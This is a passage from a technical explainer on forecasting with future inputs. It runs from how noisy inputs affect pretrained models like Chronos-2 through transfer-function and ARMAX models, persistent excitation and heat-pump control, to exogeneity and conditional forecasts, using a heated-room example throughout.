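With exact future inputs, every model forecast better than it did without them, and Chronos-2 was the most accurate. At the highest noise level, the inputs made every model's forecast worse. For Chronos-2 in California, the inputs stopped helping at a noise level of just under 1. Without the further training, they were already harmful at 0.5.

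TimesNet lost less accuracy as the noise grew. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that it is less sensitive to random disturbances because it splits a series into periodic components, but they did not test this explanation separately.

The added noise is independent from hour to hour, but real weather forecasts can be too warm for a whole day. Such errors accumulate in a building or a grid, as persistent heating errors do in the room. The noise levels in the table are therefore hard to translate into the accuracy of a real weather service.

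Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, isolated the effect of an input's quality differing between the past and the future. They generated artificial series in which an input and the target share a hidden state, so the true future input helps forecast the target. They then replaced the input with an unrelated series that had the same statistical properties, either throughout or only after the forecast origin.

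Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 0.80 with the target's history alone and 0.59 when the true input was added. When the input was useless throughout, the error was again 0.80, so the model had in effect learned from the past data to ignore it. When the input was reliable in the past but useless in the future, the error rose to 1.26. An unrelated series used as a forecast of the input has a mean squared error of twice the input's variance, far above Ashley's limit.

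Three of the other four pretrained models also had errors above 1.1 in this case. A classical state-space model that Choi and colleagues fitted to each record had an error of 1.24, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. Any method that estimates an input's usefulness from past data will overestimate it if the input's quality drops without notice.

### Intervals that leave out the input's uncertainty

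Forecasters who have no outside source for future inputs often forecast them too, which Giles (2013) warns can be a major source of error. They commonly use an ARIMA model, which uses only the input's past values. The resulting forecast adds no information to those values, so a forecaster who already uses them directly gains nothing from it.

In a linear system, forecasting the heating and plugging in its expected value gives the same temperature forecast as forecasting the temperature directly. But if the model treats the heating forecast as known, its prediction interval is too narrow, because it uses an error variance of 2.37 when the real one is 6.37. An interval meant to contain the reading 80 per cent of the time then contains it about 57 per cent of the time, or about 48 per cent when forecasting ten hours ahead.

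Choi and colleagues measured this loss on three real tasks, which were forecasting electricity load using air temperature, wind power using wind speed, and shop sales using customer numbers. Five pretrained models first forecast the input and the target together from their histories. Each model then forecast the target again, treating its own median forecast of the input as if it were known. The second step added no new information.

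The second forecast had a higher quantile loss, a score that penalises inaccurate probability forecasts, than the direct forecast in all 15 combinations of task and model. The increase ranged from about 1 to 15 per cent. Its intervals also contained the true value less often in every combination. For Chronos-2 on shop sales, an 80 per cent interval contained the true value 76.5 per cent of the time in the direct forecast and 37.4 per cent of the time in the second.

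On the wind-power task, the second step reduced every model's average point-forecast error but made the intervals much too narrow. Someone who tested only the point forecasts would have chosen to use it.

Choi and colleagues then drew 100 possible input paths from the model's forecast, predicted the target for each, and averaged the resulting distributions. This reduced the quantile loss in all 15 cases compared with using a single path, and on average it recovered most of the lost coverage. For one of the models on wind power, coverage was 71.8 per cent in the direct forecast, 25.5 per cent with a single path and 72.5 per cent with 100 paths. In general, though, coverage stayed somewhat below that of the direct forecast, which needs only one step. For a scenario, however, a single path is the right choice, because the planner wants to know what happens if the input takes exactly those values.

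### The cost of extra coefficients

Tourism researchers had long built models that forecast visitor numbers from incomes, prices and exchange rates. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared such models with methods that use only past tourism demand, on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series. The pure time-series methods were more accurate. For the yearly data, even a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, was hard to beat.

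The result does not show which weakness was to blame. The explanatory variables are not available for re-use (freerangestats.info, *Tourism competition data*, 2016), so outsiders cannot check how much of the error came from forecasting them. *Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting* (Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun, 2017), written by two of the competition's organisers and a colleague, describes forecasting these variables as a major challenge. It also notes that a typical model of this kind, using quarterly data, starts with more than 20 explanatory variables, including lagged values.

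Every coefficient is estimated with some error. In a regression with n observations, each extra coefficient adds roughly 1/n of the unexplained variance to the variance of the forecast error, even if the input's future value is known exactly. Twenty years of quarterly data are 80 observations, so 20 coefficients raise the error variance by at least a quarter. The inputs are worth including only if they explain more variance than their coefficients add.

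Suppose we add a desk lamp to the model of the heated room. The lamp accounts for a variance of 0.01, the unexplained variance is 5, and there are 100 hours of data. Estimating the lamp's coefficient adds about 5/100 = 0.05 to the expected squared error, so the forecast is better without the lamp, even though the lamp warms the room. Including it improves the forecast only with more than about 500 hours of data.

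Ashley's shrinkage formula also applies here. The lamp's t² is 100 × 0.01 / 5 = 0.2, so the best factor is 0.2 / 1.2, or a sixth. Multiplying the estimated coefficient by this factor reduces the added error to 0.008, slightly less than the 0.01 added by leaving the lamp out. *Beyond Optimal Forecasting* (2006) proves a similar result for forecasts from small samples, where the noisy forecast with the smallest mean squared error is biased towards zero.

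Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun replaced the future values of the economic variables with values already observed at the forecast origin. Their regressions could then forecast arrivals in Australia from six countries without forecasting the inputs first. This also accounts for shrinkage, because the regression estimates how well the input's past value predicts the later output.

Choosing among so many correlated variables remains difficult because a small change in the data can add a variable to the model or remove it. Bagging addresses this by repeating the selection on many resampled versions of the data and averaging the forecasts. It made the regressions more accurate in almost all settings, except in the period after the third quarter of 2008.

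Large pretrained models do not estimate a separate coefficient for each new input, but irrelevant inputs can still make their forecasts worse. When Choi and colleagues added series unrelated to the target, one model's error rose after the first series, and two others' errors rose after several. TimesFM-3, another of the five models tested, was almost unaffected and still benefited from informative inputs.

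### Relations that shift

The exception in 2008 has a different cause. Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun found that prices, exchange rates and output were reliable predictors of arrivals in Australia until the quarter when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. They conclude that forecasters need to rethink these relationships for the period after that.

Such a shift can make a model with perfectly known inputs worse than one without any. Suppose the room has a perfect thermometer and the forecaster knows every hour's heating. Draughts are then the only source of error in the model's one-hour forecast, which has an error variance of 1. Repeating the last reading has an error variance of 5.6. If someone leaves a window open and the room loses an extra 3 degrees every hour, the model's forecasts are 3 degrees too high, and its mean squared error rises to 9 + 1 = 10. Once the room has settled at its new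 average of 10 degrees, repeating the last reading again has a mean squared error of 5.6.

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of forecasting around breaks like this, arguing that shifts in the average level of a series are a main reason economic forecasts fail. After a shift, a causal model keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old average, whereas a simple extrapolation starts from the latest value, which already includes the shift. Neither method foresees the break, so both miss the heat loss in the hour when the window opens.

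The forecaster can keep using the inputs and still adapt to the open window. Adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast removes the 3-degree error after one hour. The error variance is then 2, because each error now includes the effects of both the previous hour's draught and the coming hour's. Averaging the last four errors would reduce the variance to 1.25, but the forecast would take four hours to adjust fully. In state-space terms, the open window is another hidden variable that the forecaster estimates from the readings, like the constant bias of a thermometer.

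A similar choice arises when the coefficients may have changed. Clark and McCracken compare models fitted to all past data with models fitted only to a recent window. Using only the recent window gives more current but noisier estimates. They derive weights for combining the two kinds of forecast.

A break can also favour the model with inputs, as when the room's average heating rose. Using inputs helps keep a forecast accurate when the inputs change, but the forecast can still go wrong when their effect on the output changes.

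### Retail sales with a known calendar

The M5 competition was a more favourable test of inputs than the tourism competition. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how 5,507 teams forecast daily sales at ten Walmart stores for 28 days ahead. The 42,840 series ranged from the sales of one product in one store to the total sales of all ten stores. The teams also had prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food benefits.

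The organisers ran two benchmarks that isolate the value of some of these inputs. Both used the same exponential smoothing models, which extrapolate a series from weighted averages of its past. The benchmark that also used promotions and special events was 5.7 per cent more accurate on average. Accuracy improved by 25.5 per cent for total sales and 5.6 per cent for whole stores, but fell by 0.2 per cent for single products in single stores. In the equivalent comparison for ARIMA models, the inputs improved accuracy by 13 per cent on average.

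These inputs come from a calendar, so they are known exactly in advance, and with more than five years of daily data their coefficients can be estimated with little noise. Randomness in sales still limits how much they help. Many products sell only occasionally, and a holiday's effect on one of them is tiny compared with the daily chance variation. In total sales, most of that variation cancels and the holiday's effect remains.

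All five winning teams used external information. The runner-up's main models used only calendar and price features, and a separate network extrapolated past sales to adjust those models' trend. The winners also trained their models on many series at once, so their lead of more than 20 per cent over the benchmarks does not measure the value of the inputs alone.

The most accurate of the organisers' 24 benchmarks used no inputs. It applied exponential smoothing to each product's past sales in each store and added up the forecasts. Overall, it was about as accurate as the benchmark that used promotions and events. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat it, although every team had the price and calendar data.

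## Learning the response to inputs from data

Every calculation for the heated room so far has used its true coefficients, 0.8 for the heat the room keeps and 1 for the effect of the heater. A forecaster of a real system usually has only a log of inputs and outputs and has to estimate the coefficients from it.

### A gas furnace

The standard example is the gas furnace record in Box and Jenkins's textbook. It has 296 pairs of readings taken 9 seconds apart, according to *Series J, Gas Furnace Data*, the documentation of a software package that includes it. The input is the feed rate of methane, and the output is the percentage of carbon dioxide in the gas leaving the furnace. Some of the published feed rates are negative, so they must be a rescaled version of the flow. The effects below are in those rescaled units.

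A *transfer-function model* adds a separate noise series to the input-output description, the weighted sum of past inputs:

y(t) = v₀ u(t) + v₁ u(t−1) + v₂ u(t−2) + … + N(t)

The weight v₃, for example, is the change in the output three steps after a one-off unit pulse of the input. The list of weights is infinite, but the model needs only a few numbers to describe it because each weight after the first few is a fixed fraction of the one before. The room's weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on are given by a starting value of 1 and a fraction of 0.8. The noise N has its own ARMA model, so it can be correlated over time.

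Correlating the output with the input at each lag does not reveal the weights directly, because the gas rate changes slowly and its successive values have a correlation of 0.95. If the carbon dioxide responds to the gas rate of three steps ago, it will also be correlated with the gas rates of two and four steps ago. Box and Jenkins's remedy is *prewhitening*. The forecaster fits a model to the gas rate alone and keeps only its innovations, which are roughly independent of one another. Applying the same filter to the output preserves the relation between the two series. *Transfer Function Models* (Gu, 2024) shows that the correlation between the filtered series at each lag is then proportional to the weight at that lag.

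The next table shows the weights that *BJTF Model*, an online walkthrough of the method, obtains this way. Below them, it shows the weights implied by the final model in the manual from the software company SAS.

| Steps after the pulse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prewhitened estimate | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.56 | −0.66 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
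| Final fitted model | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.67 | −0.89 | −0.49 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

The first three weights are close to zero and the fourth is not, so the delay is three steps, or 27 seconds. JMP's *Example of a Transfer Function Model* (2026) finds the same delay from the same kind of plot. The response peaks at five steps, and after that each weight is 0.55 times the previous one. The fitted weights add up to −3.2, so a permanent rise of one unit in the gas rate eventually lowers the carbon dioxide by 3.2 percentage points.

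SAS first fitted the response without a model of the noise, which left an error variance of 0.70, compared with about 10 for the output itself. But the errors were strongly correlated over time, so recent errors helped to predict the next one. Adding an autoregressive model of the noise with two lags reduced the one-step error variance to 0.059.

Knowing the gas record reduces the error variance one step ahead by at most about 55 per cent, compared with an autoregression on the last three carbon dioxide readings. In the SAS output, the carbon dioxide series has a variance of 0.131 after prewhitening. This is the error variance of a forecast that uses the last three carbon dioxide readings with coefficients fitted to the gas rate. An autoregression with three lags fitted to the carbon dioxide itself would do at least as well on these data, so 55 per cent is an upper limit.

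At longer horizons, future gas rates matter more. Gu gives a formula that splits the forecast error variance into a part from unforeseen changes in the gas rate and a part from the noise. The formula assumes that the forecaster predicts the gas rate with a separate autoregressive model. With SAS's estimates, it gives the following values.

| Steps ahead | Seconds ahead | Variance from unknown gas rates | Variance from noise |
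|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 54 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 72 | 3.1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 90 | 6.4 | 0.82 |

For the first three steps, the gas that affects the output has already entered the furnace, like the hot water in the pipe. The variance from unknown gas rates then rises slowly at first, because the gas rate is easy to predict a step or two ahead. By 90 seconds it makes up almost nine-tenths of the total variance, and a forecaster who knew the planned gas rates would avoid it. The variances in the table were calculated as if the fitted coefficients were exact. The model for the gas rate is also imperfect, since its residuals in *BJTF Model* fail a test of randomness with a p-value of 0.02.

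### ARMAX and regression with autocorrelated errors

An *ARMAX* model also explains the output by inputs and noise, but it includes past outputs in the equation:

y(t) = a₁ y(t−1) + a₂ y(t−2) + … + b₀ u(t−k) + b₁ u(t−k−1) + … + e(t) + c₁ e(t−1) + …

Here k is the delay and e is the innovation. ARMAX stands for autoregressive moving average with exogenous input. Without the lagged innovations the model is called ARX, and ordinary least squares can fit it. The heated room is exactly an ARMAX model, because eliminating its state left an equation with the last reading, the heating and a combination of present and past noise.

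In an ARMAX model, the effects of an input and a random shock fade in the same way, since both pass through the same coefficients on past outputs. This is right for the room, where a draught and a burst of heating both lose a fifth of their effect each hour, but wrong for a system whose main disturbance is something like a slowly drifting instrument. A transfer-function model lets the two effects fade at different rates.

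On the gas-furnace data, the choice of model hardly affects one-step forecasts. *BJTF Model* reports error variances, on the data used for fitting, of 0.0569 for a transfer-function model with six coefficients, 0.0554 for an ARMAX model with nine and 0.0572 for an ARX model with seven. The ARMAX model has the smallest error, but the transfer-function model scores best on one of the two standard criteria that penalise extra coefficients. The ARMAX and ARX models reproduced the response to the gas rate well but the correlations of the noise badly.

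Regression with autocorrelated errors resembles an ARMAX model but has no past outputs on the right-hand side. Each coefficient is therefore the whole effect of that input value, and only the noise carries over from one step to the next. Suppose a forecaster fits such a regression to a long log of the heated room with a perfect thermometer, using only the latest hour's heating and noise that depends on its previous value. Because this regression can't represent lingering heat, its heating coefficient comes out at about 0.6 instead of 1. Its one-hour error variance is 2.5, even when the forecaster knows the coming hour's heating, compared with 1 for the ARMAX model. Adding enough past hours of heating to the regression removes this difference.

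### Persistent excitation

No method can estimate the effect of an input that never changes. How much the input must change depends on how much the forecaster wants to learn, a requirement control theorists call *persistent excitation*.

The runs of K consecutive values in a record of T values of one input can be written as the columns of a matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order K if this matrix has rank K. A heater that always supplies 5 degrees reaches only order 1, since every column is the same. The timer that alternates between 3 and 7 degrees reaches order 2, but never order 3, however long the record, because the third row repeats the first. A heater that switches at random reaches any order that the record's length allows. With m inputs, the matrix has mK rows and must have rank mK. The matrix has T − K + 1 columns, so the record needs at least (m+1)K − 1 steps.

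### Forecasting from one record without a model

In 2005, Jan Willems and three colleagues proved a result now called the fundamental lemma. It applies to a controllable, noise-free linear system with n state variables and m inputs. If the inputs in one record of the system's inputs and outputs are persistently exciting of order L + n, then every possible input-output sequence of length L is a weighted sum of the length-L windows of that record. By the count above, the record must have at least (m+1)(L+n) − 1 steps.

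One direction of this is easy to prove, because in a linear system any weighted sum of possible sequences is also a possible sequence. The harder part is proving that weighted sums of the recorded sequences include every possible sequence. For that, the excitation has to cover L steps because a future plan can contain any L input values, and n more steps because the system can start from any state.

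This gives a forecasting recipe:

1. Cut the record into windows that each cover a few past steps and the steps to forecast.
2. Find weights for which the weighted sum of the windows reproduces the recent outputs, the recent inputs and the planned future inputs.
3. Apply the same weights to the later outputs in the windows. The result is the forecast.

For the noise-free room, with one past reading and one reading to forecast, L is 2 and n is 1, so five hours are enough. Suppose the heater adds 10 degrees in the third hour and is otherwise off, and the hourly readings are 25, 20, 16, 22.8 and 18.24. The room is now at 20 and the heater will add 5 degrees. In one window of the record, the room went from 25 to 20 without heating, and in another it went from 16 to 22.8 with 10 degrees of heating. Weighting these windows by 0.48 and 0.5 gives a starting temperature of 12 + 8 = 20 and heating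 of 5, which match the current case. The forecast is 0.48 × 20 + 0.5 × 22.8 = 21, which is correct even though the calculation didn't use the coefficient 0.8.

The recipe never computes a state either. It uses recent inputs and outputs instead, so the window must include enough of them to determine the state, which for the cart means two positions. With only one, weights that correspond to different velocities would all fit and give different forecasts. To forecast the cart's next three positions, L is 5 and the record must be at least 13 seconds long. The forecaster needs only a rough value of n, because overestimating it only lengthens the required record.

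Once the readings contain noise, five hours of data are no longer enough for the room. If each of the four readings in the example has an error of variance 1, these errors alone add about 0.8 to the variance of the forecast error. A longer record helps, but it gives many more windows than conditions. Because the windows contain noise, they can then be weighted to match the same past and plan yet produce almost any forecast. A common remedy is to choose, among the weights that match, those with the smallest sum of squares. This gives the same forecasts as a least-squares regression of the future outputs on past outputs, past inputs and future inputs.

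### How much data a noisy system needs

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth, 2026) gives guarantees for learning from a single noisy record of a system whose state is hidden. It covers stable linear predictors that forecast the next output from past inputs and outputs. With high probability, the gap between a predictor's average error on the N recorded steps and its true average error on new data is at most of the order of (ln N)ʳ / √N. The exponent r is 0 if the noise is bounded. If the noise is unbounded but rarely large, r is 1 for losses such as the absolute error and 3/2 for the squared error.

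For the squared error, this expression falls by about a third when the number of steps rises from 1,000 to 4,000. Without the logarithm, it would halve. The square root is hard to avoid because even a fixed predictor's average squared error fluctuates by chance. If the errors are normal and independent, the standard deviation of that average is 14 per cent of its expected value after 100 steps and 1.4 per cent after 10,000.

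The bound also depends on how far the chosen predictors are from a distribution that the forecaster fixed before seeing the data, so it covers many fitting methods, including maximum likelihood and Bayesian ones. Earlier bounds of this kind for recurrent networks required many independent records or noise-free models, and those for autoregressions did not cover hidden states. Petreczky and colleagues also derive bounds on the error of the estimated coefficients.

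The guarantee for forecasts assumes that new data come from the same stationary process as the record. If a controller set the inputs in the record, the guarantee also assumes that the same controller sets the inputs in the new data.

### Data from a controlled system

Suppose a thermostat now runs the heater. We measure the temperature x and the heating u as differences from their target values. The thermostat reduces the heating by 0.3 degrees for every degree that the room is too warm, so u = −0.3 x. The room still follows x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 1 u(t) + w(t), but a forecaster who has only the logs does not know the coefficients 0.8 and 1.

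Substituting the thermostat's rule gives x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t). Any pair of coefficients a and b with a − 0.3 b = 0.5 produces the same equation. The table compares three such pairs when the room is 10 degrees above target.

| a | b | Forecast with the thermostat's heating, u = −3 | Forecast if someone sets u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

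All three models fit the record equally well, and they will keep forecasting equally well as long as the thermostat controls the heating. Only the first forecasts correctly when someone overrides the thermostat. In the second, the heater has no effect. A longer record doesn't help, because the two columns of the regression are always proportional. Even so, the heating record can pass the rank test for persistent excitation, because draughts make the temperature vary at random and the heating varies with it. To tell the models apart, the forecaster needs variation in the heating that the temperature does not explain.

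Adding a small random amount to the heating makes it possible to estimate a and b separately. If u = −0.3x + r, where r has a standard deviation of half a degree and the draughts have a variance of 1, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 hours and 0.1 after 400. The random heating also makes the room less steady, raising the variance of its temperature from 1.33 to 1.67. Changing how strongly the thermostat responds to temperature also works. If it reduces the heating by only 0.1 per degree for a while, the data from that period give a − 0.1b = 0.7. Combined with a − 0.3b = 0.5 from the original setting, this gives a unique solution, a = 0.8 and b = 1.

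### Heat pumps and a pretrained model

*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large pretrained forecasting model has the same problem when used for *model predictive control*. In this method, a controller uses a forecasting model to compare many candidate plans for the future inputs, applies the first step of the best plan, and repeats the process at the next step. The controller constantly needs forecasts for inputs that differ from those in the record.

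The data come from simulations of 191 single-family houses in seven European countries, each with an air-source heat pump. The input is the setpoint for the temperature of the water the pump supplies to the heating circuit, and the output is the room temperature. The models also received past weather and weather forecasts. The main pretrained model was again Chronos-2, which uses the record it receives to infer how the inputs relate to the output, without being fitted to the house.

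#### Matched probes and the response gain

For each of 240 test cases, Amria and colleagues simulated 24 hours in one house seven times, with the same starting state and weather each time. One run kept the setpoints that the house's ordinary controller had chosen. Four runs raised or lowered them by 2 or 6 degrees, and two added or subtracted an irregular switching pattern of 6 degrees. The simulator provides the true temperature for every run, and only the setpoints differ, so any differences in temperature are their effect.

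The forecasting model then predicted all seven runs from the same past record. To score it, Amria and colleagues subtracted the average of the seven runs from each run at every time step, for both the true and the predicted temperatures. The *response gain* is the slope of a regression of the predicted deviations on the true ones. It is 1 if the model gets the size of the response right, and below 1 if the model underestimates it. For the heated room one hour ahead, the three pairs above would have gains of 1, 0 and 2, although their ordinary forecast errors are the same.

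The subtraction removes every error that the seven forecasts share, so a model that is always two degrees too warm can have a perfect gain. A model can also be very accurate and have a gain of zero. Amria and colleagues therefore also reported the mean absolute error on the run with unchanged setpoints.

#### What the record has to contain

The records were of four kinds. In the first, the ordinary controller set the input throughout. In the other three, the setpoint followed an irregular switching signal with an amplitude of 1.5, 6 or 24 degrees, which held each level for one to six hours. The records covered 1, 2, 5 or 21 days at 15-minute intervals.

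In an example with 21 days of ordinary operation, Chronos-2 forecast the next day very accurately, but its forecast did not change when the planned setpoints rose by 6 degrees. Its forecasts matched the second pair in the table, where the heater has no effect. Across the test cases, longer records of ordinary operation reduced the forecast error of all the pretrained models but did not improve their gain.

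When the record included the switching signal, the gain rose with the signal's amplitude and the record's length, approaching 1 with the largest amplitude and a 21-day record. The ordinary forecast error was higher with these records than with those without the signal, so a developer who chose by forecast accuracy alone would have picked a record that hides the effect of the heating.

The comparison model was a linear regression of future temperatures on past temperatures and on past and future setpoints and weather. It is the least-squares form of the recipe above, fitted separately to each record. It had the highest gain in most settings and the lowest forecast error on long records. Chronos-2 matched its gain only with the strongest excitation and the longest record. Even on 21 days of ordinary operation, the regression recovered a good part of the response. The ordinary controller also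 reacts to weather forecasts and to a lower comfort limit at night, so its setpoints are presumably not a fixed multiple of the temperature, and the regression can use the remaining variation. The simulated houses are also close to linear, which favors the regression.

The regression could not be fitted reliably on short records, and the fundamental lemma suggests why. A 24-hour forecast has 96 steps. With five inputs (the setpoint and four weather series), three state variables and three past steps, the lemma's condition requires a record of 6 × (99 + 3) − 1 = 611 steps, or a little over six days. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but 611 steps is the right order of magnitude. A pretrained model can instead draw on what it learned from other series.

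Two changes reduced the excitation that Chronos-2 needed. The first was to add three moving averages of the setpoint, over about half an hour, two hours and eight hours, as extra inputs. This makes sense in terms of the state, because heating's contribution to the room's temperature is a weighted sum of past heating, with smaller weights on older heating. With the averages, Chronos-2 reached the same gain from a shorter record, but its highest gain at each level of excitation did not increase.

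The second change was *fine-tuning*, or further training, on simulated houses that were not in the test. Fine-tuning on excited data improved the gain more than fine-tuning on ordinary operation, mostly when the record was short. Combined with the moving averages, it let the model predict a substantial response to heating from a single day of data, even with little or no excitation, without systematically reducing accuracy. But with unexcited records the gain stayed well below 1, and more days did not help. Fine-tuning taught the model how houses usually respond to heating, but the model still had to estimate the size of a particular house's response from that house's own record.

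#### Letting the models run the heating

In a final experiment, the forecasting models ran the heat pumps in 17 of the test houses for two days, with a new plan every 15 minutes. The cost was the energy used in kilowatt-hours plus ten times a discomfort measure that grows with the square of how far the room temperature is outside its comfort limits. The table shows the cost with linear regression and the change with Chronos-2.

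| Record at the start | Cost with linear regression | Chronos-2 as released | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days, ordinary operation | 365 | −141 | −193 | −224 |
| 5 days, ordinary operation | 179 | +139 | −4 | −33 |
| 2 days, excited | 500 | −291 | −329 | −362 |
| 5 days, excited | 162 | +64 | −17 | −16 |

With two days of data, every version of Chronos-2 did much better than the regression, which had so few data points that it caused a lot of discomfort. With five days, the regression's cost fell by half or more. It beat Chronos-2 as released, and the fine-tuned versions were at best slightly better than the regression. The standard errors are large, between 61 and 124 in the two-day comparisons, and the difference of −4 could easily be due to chance.

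Chronos-2 did surprisingly well when its record began with ordinary operation, given how poorly it had responded to the probes. Amria and colleagues suspect that the controller's own choices were the reason. The controller uses random sampling to search for a good plan, so the setpoints it applied probably varied in ways that the temperature did not determine. These setpoints became part of the record that Chronos-2 used for its next forecast, and their variation would have helped in the same way as the random addition r in the thermostat example. Amria and colleagues have not tested this explanation, and they caution that their results do not establish a direct link between the response gain and the cost of heating.

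Amria and colleagues also examined a real house in Trondheim, Norway, with a ground-source heat pump and 131 days of data from April to August 2026. The house's own controller ran the pump throughout. Chronos-2 forecast both the room temperature and the pump's power use more accurately than the linear regression at every record length. When they shifted the planned setpoints by 6 degrees, both models' forecasts hardly changed if the record was short, and responded only if it was longer. Nobody can tell whether those responses were the right size, because each day happened only once, with the setpoints the controller chose.

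## Inputs that respond to the series or are set by a decision

A thermostat makes it hard to learn the heater's effect from logged data. It also changes the meaning of a forecast based on future heating, even when the forecaster knows the room's true coefficients.

### Observed and imposed input paths

As before, x and u are differences from their target values, the room follows x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the thermostat sets u = −0.3 x. Suppose the room is on target at noon and we want to forecast its temperature at 2 p.m. If we learn that u will be −3 from 1 to 2 p.m., we can infer that the room will be 10 degrees too warm at 1 p.m., because the thermostat cuts the heating by 3 only at that temperature. The forecast for 2 p.m. is then 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 degrees above target.

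If we instead decide at noon to override the thermostat and set the heating to −3 for that hour, our decision reveals nothing about the temperature at 1 p.m. The best guess for 1 p.m. is still 0, and the forecast for 2 p.m. is 3 degrees *below* target. (A jump of 10 degrees in an hour is far outside this room's normal range, but the arithmetic is the same for smaller changes.)

The forecast formula, which sets all future disturbances to zero, is correct for an imposed path. With an observed path, zero is no longer the best guess for those disturbances, because the thermostat's later responses contain information about earlier draughts.

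Real inputs usually vary for other reasons too. If the thermostat's setting also has a random part with a standard deviation of half a degree, an observed heating of −3 suggests that the room was only about 2.6 degrees too warm at 1 p.m. The forecast for 2 p.m. is then −0.9, while the forecast for the imposed path is still −3. The two forecasts get closer as more of the input's variation comes from outside.

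This matters for models that forecast several steps ahead directly. Regressing the temperature two hours ahead on the present temperature and both hours' heating gives the second hour's heating a coefficient of 0.29, although its true effect is 1. That coefficient is right for predicting the temperature from logged heating, but it is less than a third of the true effect, which is what someone planning the heating needs. A one-step model fitted to the same log gets the effect right because it includes the temperature the thermostat was responding to. Applying it twice, with the override in the second hour, gives −3.

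Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, shows that even an ideal forecaster trained on observational data will predict the response to an imposed input from the observed association, unless it has and uses the variables that need adjusting for, such as the temperature here. Bai also built pairs of artificial systems that produce identical observational data but respond differently to an imposed input. When the record contained enough information to tell the effects apart, least squares recovered all of the true difference between them, Chronos-2 75 per cent and TiRex-2, another pretrained model, 34 per cent. On two physical systems with randomly set controls, the pretrained models' responses were two to five times too weak.

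*CovNovBench* (2026) uses the term *interventional forecasting* for forecasting when someone sets the input path. *WhatIf-Bench* writes its what-if forecasts as ordinary conditional probabilities, which is valid under its assumption that the inputs are exogenous, meaning roughly that they come from outside the system.

### Three grades of exogeneity

In *Exogeneity* (1983), Engle, Hendry and Richard complained that econometrics had no unambiguous definition of the term, and they proposed three grades of exogeneity, each for a different purpose.

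| Grade | Condition | Task that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The equation for the output, given the input, contains all the information about the effect of interest. How the input was chosen adds nothing. | Estimating the effect without modelling how the input is chosen |
| Strong | Weak exogeneity, and past outputs do not help to predict the input | Forecasting several steps ahead from a separately obtained input path |
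| Super | Weak exogeneity, and the output's equation stays the same when the rule for the input changes | Forecasting under a changed policy |

Strong exogeneity requires that the output not Granger-cause the input, a condition the thermostat violates. The heating is still weakly exogenous if its setting has a random part, since regressing the next temperature on the present temperature and heating recovers the coefficients 0.8 and 1. It is also super exogenous if these coefficients stay the same when someone reprogrammes the thermostat. A planner who overrides the thermostat needs super exogeneity but not strong exogeneity, because the override removes the feedback from temperature to heating.

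Weak exogeneity fails if the thermostat reacts within the hour. Suppose it offsets half of each draught, so the logged heating is −0.3 x(t) − 0.5 w(t) plus the random part. Regressing the next temperature on the present temperature and the heating gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0, and a longer log would not change this. The heater appears to have no effect because the thermostat adds heat when a cold draught is lowering the temperature. Like the identical pair in the earlier thermostat example, these coefficients forecast correctly only until someone overrides the thermostat.

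The computer scientist Judea Pearl has criticised these definitions for trying to express a causal idea using only probabilities. His draft note *Exogeneity Revisited* (2010) examines a common textbook version, in which an input is exogenous if the parameters of its own distribution do not appear in the distribution of the output given the input. Suppose a heater is either on or off and a room is either warm or cold. If we describe them by the probabilities of the four combinations, the two distributions share parameters, so the heater is not exogenous under this definition. If we instead use the probability that the heater is on and the probabilities of a warm room when it is on and when it is off, the distributions share no parameters, so the heater is exogenous. Whether the heater is exogenous should not depend on which parameters we choose.

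The definition from Engle and colleagues partly answers this objection because it is relative to the parameters the forecaster cares about. In the room with the fast thermostat, the heating is weakly exogenous for the regression coefficient of 0 but not for the effect of 1. But the forecaster still cannot tell from the joint distribution of heating and temperature which of the two numbers is the effect.

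Pearl himself proposes calling an input super exogenous when the output has the same distribution whether someone sets the input to a value or merely observes it at that value. An experiment can check this. In the room with the ordinary thermostat, the condition holds only among cases with the same present temperature.

### Conditional forecasts in economics

Central banks routinely ask what would happen to inflation and employment if interest rates followed a certain path. They also raise rates in response to inflation, so the interest rate is an input that responds to one of the series being forecast. The usual forecasting tool is a *vector autoregression* (VAR), a model in which each of several series depends on the past values of all of them. It has no outside inputs and includes the interest rate as one of the series.

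Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Christopher Sims published a method for forecasting under such a condition in 1984. Many combinations of future shocks would produce the required interest rates, and their method uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the most likely. To get heating of −3 from 1 to 2 p.m. in the room, the method combines a warm disturbance of 2.6 degrees before 1 p.m. with a random thermostat change of −2.2. Measured in standard deviations, their squares add up to about 26, whereas a thermostat change of −3 alone would give 36. The resulting forecast is −0.9, the same as for the observed path. To forecast the effect of a decision, one must put the whole change into the thermostat's shock, which gives −3.

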